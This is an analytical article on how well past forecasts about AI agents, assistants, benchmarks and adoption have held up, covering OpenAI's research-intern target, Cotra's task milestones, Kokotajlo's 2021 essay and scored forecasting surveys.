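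Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The Census Bureau counts firms, most of which are small, which helps to explain why its figure is lower than Gallup's. Both figures include simple uses, such as asking a chatbot to tidy up an email, so the share using agents must be smaller.

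On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected to talk of a "year of agents" and predicted a "decade of agents" instead. His test was whether people would employ an agent as they would an employee or an intern. He thought agents still needed several things, including better multimodal skills, computer use and the ability to keep learning. One year is too short to judge a ten-year forecast. Agents have since improved quickly at computer use, overtaking the human score on OSWorld, but much less at learning on the job. Karpathy would be proved wrong if agents could replace ordinary employees well before 2035.

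eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do a research intern's work, and March 2028 for a more capable system. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

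By that definition OpenAI met its intern target on time, but it also set the target, wrote the definition and did the measuring. The definition doesn't specify a success rate either. In October, OpenAI's agents had a working horizon of about two and a half hours, which on the typical slope implies that they would finish a three-day task without help about one time in eight. This doesn't refute the claim, because "under human direction" allows for help. But a system could qualify whether it finishes such tasks alone rarely or nearly always.

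OpenAI also reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. eWeek notes that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Better evidence of the agents' usefulness comes from the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen so far that one team has stopped holding them.

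### From birthday parties to mathematics papers

Cotra's January forecasts also included ten tasks in five fields. She estimated about an 80% chance that AI could do each of the five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. She scored them in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Field | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
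| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | not yet |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent, much longer game | not yet |
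| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities imply that AI would reach five of the ten milestones by the end of December, and it had reached or probably reached four by mid-August. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The doubt about the paper was whether AI could explain its results well enough, and that is still the only doubt, because AI systems have since settled far more famous problems.

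Progress in logistics only matched the forecast, although none of the steps in planning a children's party looks hard. An agent has to find a date, send invitations, track replies and order a cake that is safe for guests with allergies. Fable thought an AI had probably done this somewhere without anyone documenting it. Sol thought not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She added that it might be possible with more setup and computing than anyone would want to use for a child's birthday. She was much surer that no AI had planned a wedding, because people would pay for such a service and she would have heard of the first one.

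She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she points out that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. So the 30% to 50% figure is probably too high for everyday work in general.

### An assistant for everyone

Bill Gates made the most detailed early promise of a personal agent in a November 2023 essay, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. He wrote that within five years people would no longer need a different app for each task, because they would tell their device in ordinary language what they wanted. He also expected that anyone online could have an AI assistant far more advanced than the technology of the time.

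The deadline is November 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The promise that anyone could have an assistant requires only that assistants be available, which looks achievable. Google and OpenAI both launched personal agents in 2026, although only for some customers in some countries. Ending the switching between apps would require most people to change how they use a computer, and after three of the five years there is little sign that they are doing so.

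Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, went further in September 2023, telling CNBC that everyone would have an AI personal assistant within five years. If he meant literally everyone, the prediction will almost certainly fail, since about half of US adults didn't use chatbots in early 2026. If he meant that everyone could have one, it is nearly the same as Gates's prediction. A year later, as head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, he published *An AI companion for everyone*, a title that can't be scored as a forecast because it gives no date and no criterion for judging it.

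Few precise forecasts cover how assistants would learn from their users. One appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts with verdicts. The forum user Testingthewaters expected that within six months a small model would perform about as well as GPT-4 while constantly updating its own weights, with effectively no limit on how much it could take in. The verdict was "False". Such a model would have partly provided the on-the-job learning that Patel finds missing.

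### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an essay that covers autonomous, multimodal and personalised AI. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as if it had already happened. He meant it as one plausible story and expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

He predicted that in 2022 OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would all have huge multimodal models trained on images, video and perhaps sound. That was about a year too soon. OpenAI released GPT-4, which could process images as well as text, in March 2023.

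By contrast, he underestimated how much chatbot use would grow. He expected growth to slow in 2024 because most people who enjoyed talking to chatbots would already be doing so. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by July 2025.

His forecast for 2026 begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." It describes assistants doing useful economic work, including everything people in 2021 had dreamed of, such as going online and buying a USB stick when asked. The prediction was on time for programming. Shopping assistants were also available on time, but not many people rely on them yet.

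Kokotajlo also imagined a companion that would play video games with its user and chat intelligently about them. That hasn't become a common product. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026), he explains that processing a game's images takes an enormous number of visual tokens and that the feature would earn little extra revenue. A rough calculation supports his point about tokens, since at 256 vectors per image and ten images a second, a game would fill a million-token context window in six and a half minutes.

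Kokotajlo was partly wrong about how agents would develop. He expected companies to train them on games, and AI to reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, although its opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine. Companies then trained their agents mostly on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo was right about the outcome and its approximate date, though he told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

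In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader split Kokotajlo's story for 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and scored 19 as fully correct, 9 as partly correct and 7 as wrong. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect of predictions made further ahead. The reader spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mainly on intuition. Technical claims seemed to do better than claims about society, and Kokotajlo concedes that he probably overestimated AI propaganda.

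### Are benchmark forecasts too slow and forecasts of use too fast?

Many people think forecasters underestimate AI on benchmarks but overestimate it in everyday life. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament supports the claim about benchmarks. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

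The yearly survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gives a more mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, most of whom answered around the end of 2024, with the results a year later.

| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
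| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two predicted too little progress and one predicted too much. Some of the errors are larger than the percentages suggest. In log-odds, as on the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was about 1.9 times the predicted amount on Cybench, 1.4 times on OSWorld and half on SWE-bench Verified. The test itself may account for part of the SWE-bench shortfall, because many of its checks turned out to reject correct solutions.

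Revenue was the clear exception, as the forecast was barely half the actual figure. The forecast started from an outdated value, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But applying the implied 3.4-fold growth to the better starting figure of $6.4 billion still gives only about $22 billion. Cotra, who came third among the 421, made the opposite of the usual errors. She overestimated almost every benchmark and predicted $17 billion in revenue.

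The longer record of the annual State of AI Report (2026) also goes against the pattern. Its predictions about companies, products and adoption scored 75%, counting partly correct ones as half, while its predictions about research scored 63%. These percentages come from 10 and 16 forecasts respectively, so judging two forecasts differently could reverse the order.

Whether forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend partly on who made them and how far ahead they looked. Superforecasters looking several years ahead in 2022 underestimated progress, while people who already expected rapid progress often overestimated how much would happen in the next year or so. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of 75% on the difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might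 reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, and models didn't pass 8 hours until about six months later.

Different kinds of AI use have also grown at different speeds. Chatbot use and revenue both grew faster than forecasters expected, and coding agents spread quickly. People have been slower to delegate errands to AI. One likely reason is that users can read a chatbot's answer or run a program before relying on it, whereas a wrong booking costs money before anyone notices. So the usual pattern describes personal assistants fairly well, but not chatbots or programming tools. Revenue can also multiply without many new users if companies start running agents all day.

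### Which predictions people remember

The predictions people remember are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true. By luck alone, one or two of them should get at least eight right, and journalists will want to interview those people.

Kokotajlo's record is better evidence than that, because he published a long, specific story in advance and others could score dozens of its claims. OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so some people valued his judgement before most of the outcomes were known. Still, readers went back to check his essay in 2025 largely because it already seemed accurate, and they didn't do the same for similar stories that went wrong in their first year.

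People also score famous forecasts that failed or whose outcome is still unclear. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, the scorecard rates three as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. It marks one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

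The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions each year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. The report's team grades its own predictions but publishes a reason for every verdict. Many of the wrong predictions were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked this wrong in 2024, but developers passed the threshold later.
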